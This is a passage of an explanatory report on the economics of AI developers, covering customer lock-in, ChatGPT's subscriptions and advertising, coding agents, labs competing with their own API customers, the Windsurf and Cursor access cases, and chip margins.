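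They call one of these embedding. As a company uses an AI product, the product accumulates things a rival's lacks, such as past conversations, uploaded documents and instructions for particular jobs, so switching takes work. For example, a firm with 100 employees could save $10 a month on each by changing supplier, or $12,000 a year. If each employee needs five hours to set up and learn the new product, at $50 an hour, the move costs $25,000. The saving takes more than two years to cover that, so the current supplier can charge somewhat more than its rivals and keep the customer.

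AI developers can't easily access a company's most valuable records, which are usually in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that developers could instead control the agents that connect those systems and carry work between them, but a customer may be able to swap one agent for another.

An ecosystem protects a product when each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Windows had many users, so developers wrote programs for it, and those programs attracted more users. OpenAI tried something similar with its GPT store, where people could publish customised versions of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapur consider it a failure. They think the plugins for Anthropic's Claude add too little to keep users from leaving.

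Developers might build a stronger ecosystem by training models on customers' own data, because each customer would improve the product for the next. Companies have mostly refused to allow this. Narayanan and Kapur think a developer might need to persuade only one customer in each industry to start the process. The developer might have to offer that customer a lot, because the customer would be helping to train a tool that its competitors could buy.

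Contracts and bundles give developers commercial protection against rivals. Suppose a company pays $1 million in advance for a year's use and has used $700,000 of it by October. Its next $300,000 of tokens costs nothing extra, so buying from a rival, even at half the price, would add to its spending until the credit runs out. However, experienced purchasing departments at large companies can insist on terms that let them leave, and competition regulators can easily spot a restrictive contract.

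Bundling is probably more powerful. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Google Workspace, so AI can look free to a customer that already pays for the office software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable office suite.

Behavioural protection comes from users' habits and attachments. Users learn how to get good results from one company's agent, and may get worse at doing the work without it. They can also become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT in 2025, so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back. This attachment is also a problem for a company that has to replace its models every few months.

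Quality is also hard to judge in work such as writing or business advice. Economists call a service a credence good if buyers can't tell how good it was even after receiving it, as with much legal advice. People who buy such services rely on reputation, and a cheaper rival has trouble proving it is just as good. A good reputation protects a developer less in coding, where a customer can run the program and see whether it works.

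The last of the five reasons is pricing. A developer that sells a product can charge for results, for example by taking a fee for each support question resolved or a share of the money saved, so its income depends on what the work is worth to the customer. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". Narayanan and Kapur expect this to work mainly once customers find it hard to switch, because until then a rival can offer to do the same job for a smaller fee.

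Charging by result also gives both sides reasons to cheat. At $1 for each resolved question, a store could put three questions into one ticket and pay $1 for all three, and the developer could close tickets without solving the problem. To prevent this, the developer has to know enough about the customer's business to check the results, and Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies don't yet have the staff or the systems for that.

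Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, nevertheless expects Anthropic to move towards a price per completed task. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Lauricella remarked that some companies' bills had soared because they depended on what individual programmers did, and Rolfes gave Uber as an example. A price per task would make bills easier to predict, but Anthropic would have to pay for every failed attempt.

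### ChatGPT's subscribers

OpenAI depends on its own product much more than Anthropic does. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and its weekly users rose by 200 million in two months to 1.2 billion by early November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

The number of people paying for ChatGPT grew by about 70% in the nine months to early December, when OpenAI said it had more than 100 million. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, but that figure left out business plans, which the new total includes (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying business users in February at more than 9 million, which brings the total for that month to about 59 million.

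If the 100 million subscribers paid an average of $20 a month, the price of the Plus plan, they would bring in $24 billion a year. That would be about half of OpenAI's run-rate revenue, which *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put at $50 billion in October. The true average could be higher or lower, because OpenAI sells both a cheaper plan and much more expensive ones.

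OpenAI's revenue has not kept up with its number of users. Its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, below its projections for the quarter, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. OpenAI had added users and released new flagship models over the previous two months without a visible rise in sales, though that is a short period, and the figures are rounded and come from unnamed sources.

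Habit may be ChatGPT's best protection against competitors. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, which should make them less likely to leave. Their heavier use also costs OpenAI more, and those on free or fixed-price plans pay nothing extra for it.

### Why free users are expensive

Most internet companies can add a user for almost nothing. A news site can show one article to a million people, but a chatbot has to produce a new answer to every request.

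The cost of each answer depends heavily on the model. Suppose a free user sends 25 messages a week, each using 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At OpenAI's list prices, a year of these messages would cost about $1.14 on its small GPT-5.6 Luna model and $52 on its flagship GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but the difference between the models explains why a company would give free users a small model, or only a few messages on a large one.

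Actual costs seem to have been well above the lower figure. Estimates by Sevilla and colleagues imply that in late 2025 OpenAI was spending $5 billion or $6 billion a year on computing for free users. That is $6 or $7 a year for each of the roughly 840 million people who were using ChatGPT without paying in February.

### Advertising and shopping

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 to help pay for these users. By the end of August, advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Friar said in early December that the run rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes'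 *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

The $3 billion figure follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so it is probably too high to last. It is about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate. Divided among 1.1 billion free users, it comes to about $2.70 each a year, less than half of the $6 or $7 that a free user seems to have cost in late 2025. Cheaper tokens may have narrowed that gap, though heavier use would have widened it.

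Advertising can keep growing only if the advertisements work. Some advertising agencies complained in August that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The number of advertisers has risen a lot since then, which suggests that many companies want to try advertising on ChatGPT but doesn't show how many will stay.

OpenAI could also earn money when people buy things through ChatGPT. A shopper who asks for waterproof boots under $100 has told OpenAI what they want and the most they want to spend. Very few people shop this way so far. According to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday.

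Large shops may also refuse to cooperate. Amazon buys advertisements in ChatGPT but blocks OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect information from web pages (Scanlon, 2026, *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*). Amazon seems willing to pay for customers who come from ChatGPT as long as they shop on Amazon. It profits from product searches itself, so it has little reason to let a chatbot handle them.

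### Browsers and the planned device

OpenAI reaches most of its customers through other companies' phones and browsers. In October 2025 it launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which puts the chatbot beside whatever page a person has open and lets it click and fill in forms. That could make ChatGPT more useful and give OpenAI a better idea of what its users want to buy. But browsers are free, and Google can add Gemini to Chrome, which most people already have.

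OpenAI also plans to sell a device. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware startup founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The first product will be a doughnut-shaped speaker with moving parts, costing $300 or more, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). It will have a camera and a battery but no screen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026).

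The speaker is not yet on sale. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reported plans to release it in early 2027, and said OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*, also expects the speaker in 2027 and reports that it will control household appliances and learn its owner's habits.

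Sales of the speaker alone would be unlikely to cover the price OpenAI paid for io. If OpenAI kept $90 from each $300 speaker after manufacturing, it would need to sell about 72 million. Each speaker would also use computing power whenever someone spoke to it. But OpenAI also gained a design team from the purchase and will probably make other devices. A speaker that knows a household's routines could also make people slower to cancel their subscriptions.

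### Coding and office agents

Agents for work are a different business, because one customer can use a very large number of tokens and an employer usually pays. Anthropic's Claude Code works inside a software project. To fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Each step is another request to the model. Claude Cowork does similar work with office documents. OpenAI also has a coding agent, Codex.

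Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. He told Lauricella that Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue that quarter was about $19 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 13% of it. The share may be much larger now, but Anthropic's accounts don't separate sales of its agents from plain API sales.

OpenAI is building agents for office work too. In September it introduced Dots, assistants that people can message through Slack or Microsoft Teams and that keep working on their own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that they learn their owner's preferences and remember past decisions. This is an example of embedding. 송 adds that users can't delete a Dot's memories one at a time. OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK at launch. Forlini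 suggests that their strict privacy laws could be the reason, which would limit how widely developers can use embedding to protect their products.

Forlini also describes ChatGPT Space, where people and agents edit documents, spreadsheets and slides together. Customers who keep their files there have less reason to export them to Google Docs, and they have more to transfer if they leave OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapur think the greatest lock-in would come from a "digital worker" that joins every team in a company. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major developer. A digital worker would pick up knowledge that nobody had written down, and the company might find it almost impossible to remove. Developers would also be competing for what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Narayanan and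 Kapur expect companies to resist this idea more than any other, for these same reasons.

### Heavy users on fixed fees

Many AI products charge a fixed monthly fee for each individual subscriber or, when a business is buying, for each employee with access (a "seat"). These subscriptions are very profitable when people don't use what they pay for. A company that buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month each pays $360,000 a year even if half of them go unused.

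Agents make heavy use much more likely, because they can work all night, while a person can type only so many messages. Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 per task at list prices in the FrontierCode test. If serving it costs Anthropic 40% of the list price, a subscriber paying $200 a month becomes unprofitable after 39 such tasks in a month, or about two each working day.

Developers that charge a fixed fee rely on light users to pay for the heavy ones. Suppose 100 people pay $200 a month. Ninety of them use $80 of computing each and ten use $1,000 each, so the developer spends $17,200 and has $2,800 left. If five of the light users become heavy ones, the cost rises to $21,800 and the developer loses $1,800. A fixed fee also attracts the people who expect to use the product most.

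Developers usually address this problem by limiting usage on each plan. In September OpenAI introduced a $500 plan with the highest allowance and a faster version of Codex. Forlini reports that OpenAI also reduced the allowance on its $200 plan without reducing the price, although it removed a five-hour usage limit. The smaller allowance is in effect a price increase for heavy users.

Usage limits also affect revenue. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November, a billing mistake undercounted subscribers' use. OpenAI fixed it about a week later and warned subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster with the Astra model, according to Ammon News. An allowance that had lasted ten hours would last about seven. Some subscribers will have to buy more credits or move to a more expensive plan, but others may try a competitor's agent while they wait for their allowance to reset.

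Narayanan and Kapur say current subscription prices are subsidised below cost. They don't expect demand to disappear when the subsidies end, because they think AI will become essential to most office work and companies will be willing to pay much more for it. That may be right about AI in general, but a customer willing to pay $500 a month may still choose a rival that charges $200.

The consumer and workplace routes differ in ways that matter for profit:

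| | Consumer chatbot | Coding and office agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | ChatGPT, including its business plans, brings in most of OpenAI's revenue | Claude Code was about 13% of Anthropic's sales in early 2026 |
| Cost to serve | Small for each message, but eleven in twelve users pay nothing | Often several dollars for a difficult task, usually with a paying customer |
| Ease of leaving | Very easy to open another app, though saved memories stay behind | Code and files are easy to move, but connections, instructions and habits take time to rebuild |

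Workplace agents currently look like a better business than consumer products. Developers can charge by the token when a fixed fee would lose money, and the work is valuable enough that many customers accept the cost. Consumers are probably more loyal to a familiar brand, but most won't subscribe, so developers have to find another way to earn money from them.

### Doubts about lock-in

So far there is little evidence that AI products keep customers who would otherwise leave. Narayanan and Kapur mostly give examples of things developers are trying, and accept that several may not last. Anthropic's existing customers multiplied their spending in a year, but this was during a boom in agents, when few had a reason to leave. A better test is whether customers stay when a rival's model is better or cheaper. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when users were unhappy with some of its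 models, so Claude Code can't have protected it completely.

Microsoft and Google have a large head start in offices. They already store the documents and email that an agent needs, and their sales staff can add AI to contracts that customers would renew anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic must persuade the same customers to approve a new supplier and a separate bill, and they often rent computing power from Microsoft and Google. Still, existing customers don't guarantee success, as ChatGPT gained its 100 million subscribers while Google was giving away Gemini.

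Selling API access may also be a better business than the case for products assumes. Rolfes gives the example of Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and offers them access to Claude. In July its customers paid 13.6% less per token on average but used 59% more tokens, so their spending rose 37%. Rolfes attributes this to the Jevons paradox. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be above 3, far higher than the 1.11 Demirer and colleagues estimated. Many of Vercel's customers would probably have used more tokens even at the old price.

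Open standards could weaken lock-in further. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to other software, and OpenAI and Google have since adopted it. A company that connects its sales records to Claude through the protocol can use the same connection with a competitor's agent. The standard also helps developers by giving their agents access to systems such as Salesforce that hold a customer's data. But Narayanan and Kapur think that if every agent can use the same connections, the profits may go to the companies that assemble agents for businesses, or stay with the businesses themselves.

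## When the API seller competes with its own customers

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compete with coding tools whose makers buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that supplies its rivals sets one of their largest costs, decides which of its models they can use, and can see from their bills how fast they are growing.

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described Anthropic's new industry-specific tools as a threat to companies that build their own tools on Claude. On 26 October, the day it filed its prospectus, Anthropic said it may compete with application startups from "time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

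### The price squeeze

Suppose a lab sells a coding agent for $200 a month, and the subscription covers 100 million tokens. Serving a million tokens costs the lab $2, and it sells them through its API for $5. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs the lab $200, so the lab breaks even. An application developer whose customer uses that many tokens pays the lab $500. The developer would have to charge more than $500 a month to make a profit, while the lab offers a similar agent for $200.

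Economists call this a price squeeze or margin squeeze. The supplier leaves too small a gap between the price of the input and the price of the finished product for a rival to cover its costs. The lab can do this without selling below its own cost. If it had to pay the API price for tokens, as its rivals do, it would lose $300 a month on this subscriber.

Most subscribers use less than their full allowance, and the lab's interests change with how much they use:

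| Tokens used in a month | Lab's profit from its own $200 subscription | Application developer's token bill | Lab's profit if the customer uses the application developer's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $160 | $100 | $60 |
| 40 million | $120 | $200 | $120 |
| 100 million | $0 | $500 | $300 |

An application developer that matches the $200 price keeps $100 from a light user, keeps nothing from a moderate user and loses $300 on a heavy user. But the lab earns more from a heavy user who stays with the application developer than from one who subscribes directly to the lab.

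So driving the application developer out of business may not raise the lab's profits. If all the developer's customers were light users, the lab would earn more if at least 38% of them moved to its own agent. If they all used 40 million tokens, the lab would need every one of them to move. A lab might still accept lower profits for a while, hoping to raise its price once customers have built up habits and stored instructions in its product.

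Application developers also pay less than the example suggests. Coding agents read the same files repeatedly, so caching cuts their bills sharply, and large customers get discounts. An application developer can also send easy requests to a cheaper model. Sending 70 million of the 100 million tokens to an open-weight model at 50 cents per million cuts its bill from $500 to $185, so it can compete at $200 again. The lab can also save money by using smaller models, so the developer's savings narrow the cost gap but don't close it.

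The gap between subscription and API prices has caused disputes. A customer who gets $500 worth of tokens for $200 will want to use them in other companies' programs. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside coding tools, such as the open-source agent OpenCode, that signed in with a customer's Claude subscription. In April it told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, and that they would have to pay for these separately. Anthropic said it hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use tokens, and that it had to manage limited capacity. Critics replied that customers had already paid for their tokens and should be free to use them anywhere.

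Anthropic's explanation is plausible, given how much computing such agents use. But whatever the motive, the rule puts rival tools at a disadvantage, because their users pay the API price for Claude while Claude Code users can pay the subscription price.

### Disadvantaging rivals without raising prices

A lab can also hurt application developers while charging them the same as everyone else. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, built a formal model of this. One lab sells API access to a number of application developers and also runs its own application. Users choose among all the applications, and each is more likely to pick one that offers better quality for its price. The quality of an application depends partly on the lab and partly on its own maker:

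quality = α × inference quality + (1 − α) × the developer's own work

α is the share of quality that comes from inference. Besanson puts it at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing. The lab first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each application will get. Application developers then decide whether to build on its model, how much work to put in and what to charge.

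The lab can disadvantage them in several ways:

- It can give them slower responses, lower usage limits or less room for long documents than its own application gets, or hold back some features.
- If it runs an assistant that picks tools for people, it can steer requests to its own tools.
- It can keep its most capable model away from them altogether.

Besanson discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of withholding a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to only about a dozen partners, excluding roughly 95% of its paying customers. Besanson does not consider this foreclosure, because Anthropic had published its safety reasons, planned a wider release and included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners.

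A lab in the model gains from poor service to rivals, because some of their users move to its own application. It also loses API revenue, because some application developers give up or go elsewhere. It gives its own application better service than its rivals when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from discriminating. The lab earns a margin of m on each user of its own application, which has a share S of all users, while each rival has a share s. The right side is the API revenue at risk, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that an application developer builds on the lab's model, q is the quality of service the developer gets, and η is the percentage by which the number of developers falls when that quality drops by 1%. A lab therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own product is very profitable, and less when API access is expensive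 or application developers leave easily.

An example with invented figures shows how much the ease of leaving matters. Suppose the lab's application has 40% of users and a margin of 1, each rival has 10%, α is 0.75, p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. The lab's costs rise with the quality of service it provides, at a rate set by a constant of 0.24. If η is 0.5, the lab gives its own application a service quality of 0.75 out of 1 and its rivals 0.50. If η is 1, so that application developers respond twice as strongly, the lab raises its rivals' quality to 0.73 and the difference almost disappears. The example simplifies by holding market shares fixed.

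Easy switching therefore weakens the result most. Besanson says that routing software and other tools that work with any model reduce a lab's incentive to discriminate, because application developers can move their requests to another supplier. The incentive is strongest where a product depends on features specific to one model. The formula also covers only one lab, although application developers can buy from at least three major ones. Besanson leaves competition between labs for later work.

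Switching to another AI model can be easy at first and become harder later. In an extension of the economic model, the lab treats everyone equally while application developers are deciding which AI model to build on. Once they have built their products around the lab's model, it lowers their quality of service until they are only just willing to stay. If switching would cost a company $1 million, the lab can make its service worth up to $1 million less to that company without losing it as a customer.

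The model may overstate the danger. It assumes that each application developer pays the lab a fixed fee, so the lab loses nothing when a rival loses users unless the rival gives up completely. Real labs charge by the token, so they lose revenue with every user who leaves a rival's application. A difference in service quality also doesn't prove sabotage. In the example above, six sevenths of the left side is the lab's gain from improving its own application, and only one seventh is its gain from taking users away by making rivals worse.

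Besanson also uses the model to rank the labs by their incentive to discriminate. Google ranks first, with an estimated quality gap of 0.27, followed by OpenAI with 0.20. Anthropic's gap is only about 0.02 in consumer products, but Besanson recommends monitoring its coding tools. The ranking may be sensible, but the estimates don't follow from the formula. With Besanson's values for Google, the left side of the formula is at most about 0.08, and the gap must be smaller than that.

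By April 2026 Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than rival tools built on its API. Some programmers had complained that Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before Opus 4.7 came out, and suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of machines would have looked the same from outside. To tell the two explanations apart, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own product and its API at the same time of day, and repeating this for months.

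### When the lab owns the application

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one application developer that can choose between two labs, whereas Besanson studies many applications that depend on one lab. In the first period, only one lab sells a model. The developer pays that lab a licence fee for each unit of use and works on adapting the model to its product. In the second period, a rival lab offers a model at a low fee.

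The application developer's experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. Anything the first lab has published about its model also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, because the developer can reuse some of its earlier work. The developer's choice of model in the second period depends on which effect is larger.

Xu and colleagues then consider a merger between the first lab and the application developer. The licence fee disappears, so only one company adds a margin, which avoids double marginalisation. The merged company keeps all the revenue from each user and has more reason to improve the product. But it has to use its own model in both periods, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

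In the paper's example, without a merger, the lab charges a fee equal to half of what the application earns from each unit of use. If experience doesn't help at all, the merger doubles the application's quality in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.3. In the second period, an independent application developer would switch to the rival's model and reach 14.1, while the merged company would stay at 6.3. Overall, the merger leaves users much worse off.

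The merger looks better as experience becomes more valuable. Calculated from the formulas with the same values, the merged company's profit exceeds that of the two separate companies once experience cuts the cost of further adaptation by about 44%. Users benefit only once the cut reaches about 52%, so between those points the merger raises profit but harms users.

If the application developer would have stayed with the first lab anyway, nothing is lost by merging, and everyone in the economic model benefits from removing the fee. The harm is also smaller if the merged company can use the rival's model for some of its work. But Xu and colleagues assume that both labs' models are about equally capable. When the leading lab changes every few months, an application that can use only one lab's model will sometimes be stuck with a worse one. They also include only one application, so their results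 don't measure the harm to competing application developers.

### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025 Anthropic restricted direct access to Claude for Windsurf, an AI coding assistant company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article written by ChatGPT, calls this the clearest case of its kind because the cause was competition over who would own the customer. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay.

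Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which then regained access to Claude. Anthropic had kept selling Claude to Cursor throughout, although Cursor was a bigger competitor to Claude Code than Windsurf was. This suggests Anthropic objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf rather than to rival coding tools in general.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor after Musk's SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of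 SpaceX. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. But it also said it would not supply Cursor with future models, so Cursor would miss GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention Codex, which competes with Cursor. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and competed with it in some form for most of that time, so Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, is probably the main reason for the decision. SpaceX develops its own models, and OpenAI had reason to fear distillation. Still, the decision benefits Codex whatever OpenAI's motive.

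In Xu and colleagues' model, the merged company chooses to give up rival models. Cursor's case shows that rival labs can also refuse to sell to a company that a competitor owns.

Cursor had already been reducing its dependence on the labs. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. It confirmed the use of Kimi only after users noticed, and said most of the computing for the final model had gone into its own training. By July it was also offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

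An application developer that trains its own model is partly protected from a price squeeze, since it no longer has to buy every token at a lab's price. But it needs enough users to spread the cost of training over, and a model nearly as good as the labs' best. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has also begun training its own models, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese article relaying reporting by The Information.

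### Legal software

Both labs entered the market for legal software in 2026. Anthropic launched a tool that helps with contract review, among other tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* quotes a commentator named McCarron, who said the tool had some functions that not every contract software company offered, but that it helped individual employees and was not a platform for a whole organisation. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the launch did not change his company's strategy, and that Claude remained one of the models its customers used.

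In May Anthropic added 12 plugins for areas such as corporate, regulatory and employment law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) described the company as trying to become a major direct provider of legal technology.

Spellbook makes software for drafting and reviewing contracts in Microsoft Word, so Claude's legal tools were a potential threat to it. But Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that the number of lawyers asking to see Spellbook's product rose from about 200 a week in December to 450 a week after the news about those tools. The figures come from Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, who has an interest in showing that the labs aren't a threat, and they count requests for demonstrations, not sales. Still, the increase is large, and it makes sense that lawyers who read about AI would look at several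 products.

Anthropic's launch of Claude for Legal may have hurt Anthropic more than Spellbook. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had moved spending to OpenAI after the launch.

However, OpenAI also competes with its API customers. In September it launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for legal work. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) says that API customers, including Harvey and Legora, will be able to build on it too. Ambrogi's *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (2026) reports that the launch also included 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal software companies. Spellbook has therefore moved from one competitor to another. Its main protection is that two labs want its business, and OpenAI's approach at least lets application developers benefit from what it builds.

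Price seems to matter to API customers at least as much as whether the seller competes with them. Anthropic has been strict about discounts for companies that use up the tokens they bought in advance, which has given OpenAI an opening, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. Parekh reports that by October, OpenAI's deep discounts had drawn business away from Anthropic at the coding company Replit and the payroll software company Rippling. Such switching limits both a price squeeze and the discrimination in Besanson's model, and also reduces Anthropic's API revenue.

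### Will labs stop selling their models?

Naveen Rao, then an executive at the data company Databricks, predicted early in 2025 that every developer of closed models would stop selling API access within two or three years, leaving only open models available that way. He thought closed developers wanted to build something that wasn't a commodity, and would need their own applications to deliver it. Databricks stood to benefit from such a shift, since it helps companies run open models.

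Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made a more cautious prediction on his blog Interconnects in June 2026. He expects the labs' API businesses to decline, and expects the labs to release their best models in their own products before offering them through the API. The labs would do this to save scarce computing power, make distillation harder and concentrate on more profitable uses. He thinks the change will be obvious in five to ten years, but that for now the shortage of computing power and investors' subsidies determine prices.

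Lambert's reasoning depends on people paying a large premium for the best coding agents. He says he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he has now. If many people would do the same, a lab short of chips would earn more by using them for its own agent than by selling tokens to someone else. In the example above, a $2,000 subscription would leave the lab $1,800 from its heaviest user, compared with $300 through the API.

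So far, the labs haven't done what Rao predicted. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sold their best widely available models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, through their APIs. Rao's deadline falls between early 2027 and early 2028, so he could still be right, but neither company has shown signs of closing its API.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex gives Lambert's view a little more support. OpenAI released the model to ChatGPT subscribers in early February 2026, but API customers had to wait until later that month. OpenAI said the delay was for safety reasons. The restrictions on Mythos are weaker evidence, because Anthropic withheld it from its own subscribers as well.

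Safety restrictions could affect API customers more than the labs' own products. 龙 reports that the Trump administration has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, and that customers need individual approval for access in the meantime. Anthropic has also deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks, and the labs don't have to accept such limits in their own applications. Some investors have warned application developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own products.

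Stopping distillation is a less convincing reason to close an API. Delaying API access would give a lab more time before rivals could copy its model, but they could still collect answers from its chatbot or coding agent. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible.

Closing an API would put a lot of revenue at risk. According to Besanson, the API brought in about 34% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then $25 billion, so the API was worth about $8.5 billion a year. Anthropic has more to lose. If the 79% of its revenue that it classes as consumption-based still applied in the third quarter, that revenue came to about $13.4 billion. Suppose half of it was plain API sales with a gross margin of 60%. Closing the API would then cost Anthropic about $4 billion of gross profit a quarter, compared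 with an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. It could recover part of this only if customers switched to its own products.

Many of them couldn't easily do that. A shop that uses Claude to answer customers' questions needs a model it can build into its own website, and a coding agent is no substitute. If Anthropic alone closed its API, the shop would go to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. 龙 adds that if Anthropic, as the leading API seller, used access to hold back competitors, it could face a large antitrust investigation.

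Releasing models late would cost less, but could still cost a lot. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so a three-month delay would use up half of a model's best-selling period. Customers would buy the older model in the meantime, unless another lab offered something better.

A lab can avoid most of that loss by delaying access only for the few customers that worry it. Anthropic did this to Windsurf and OpenAI to Cursor, while both kept selling to almost everyone else. The application developers most at risk are therefore probably those that compete directly with a lab's main product or might be bought by another lab.

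## Why developers design their own chips

An application developer pays a lab's margin on every token it buys, and the lab pays a chipmaker's margin on the chips that produce the tokens. Most of those chips come from Nvidia, which earns a gross margin of about 75% on its Blackwell systems, according to Nishball and colleagues. At that margin, a chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000. A lab that designs its own chip hopes to keep some of the difference.

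### Nvidia's share of the rent

An H100 costs roughly $30,000, according to Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to 68 cents an hour. The owner's full cost of $1.40 an hour, Patel's estimate, also covers the server, the network, the building, electricity and interest. If Nvidia's margin on the H100 is 75% too, the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour divides up as follows:

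| One hour of a rented H100 | Cents |
|---|---|
| Making the chip | 17 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 51 |
| Server, network, building, electricity and interest | 72 |
| Margin of the company that owns the chip | 95 |

Nvidia's margin is about 22% of the rent for its chips. If Anthropic had used only rented Nvidia chips in the second quarter of 2026, that margin would have accounted for about 10 of the 48 cents that Anthropic spent on computing per dollar of revenue. That is $1.2 billion over the quarter, more than Anthropic's operating profit. The real figure is lower because Anthropic does much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips, but those companies presumably add their own margins.

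Nvidia also marks up the memory it buys for its systems. At a 75% margin on Blackwell boards, $1 of memory costs the customer $4. Memory prices rose sixfold in a year, so this markup matters more than it used to.

A lab that designs its own chip can't save the whole 51 cents, because it has to pay for the kind of design and programming work that Nvidia funds out of its gross margin.

### Two margins on the same token

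The economist Joseph Spengler argued in 1950 that when two companies in a supply chain each add a monopoly margin, customers pay more and the companies together earn less than if they were a single company. Economists call this double marginalisation.

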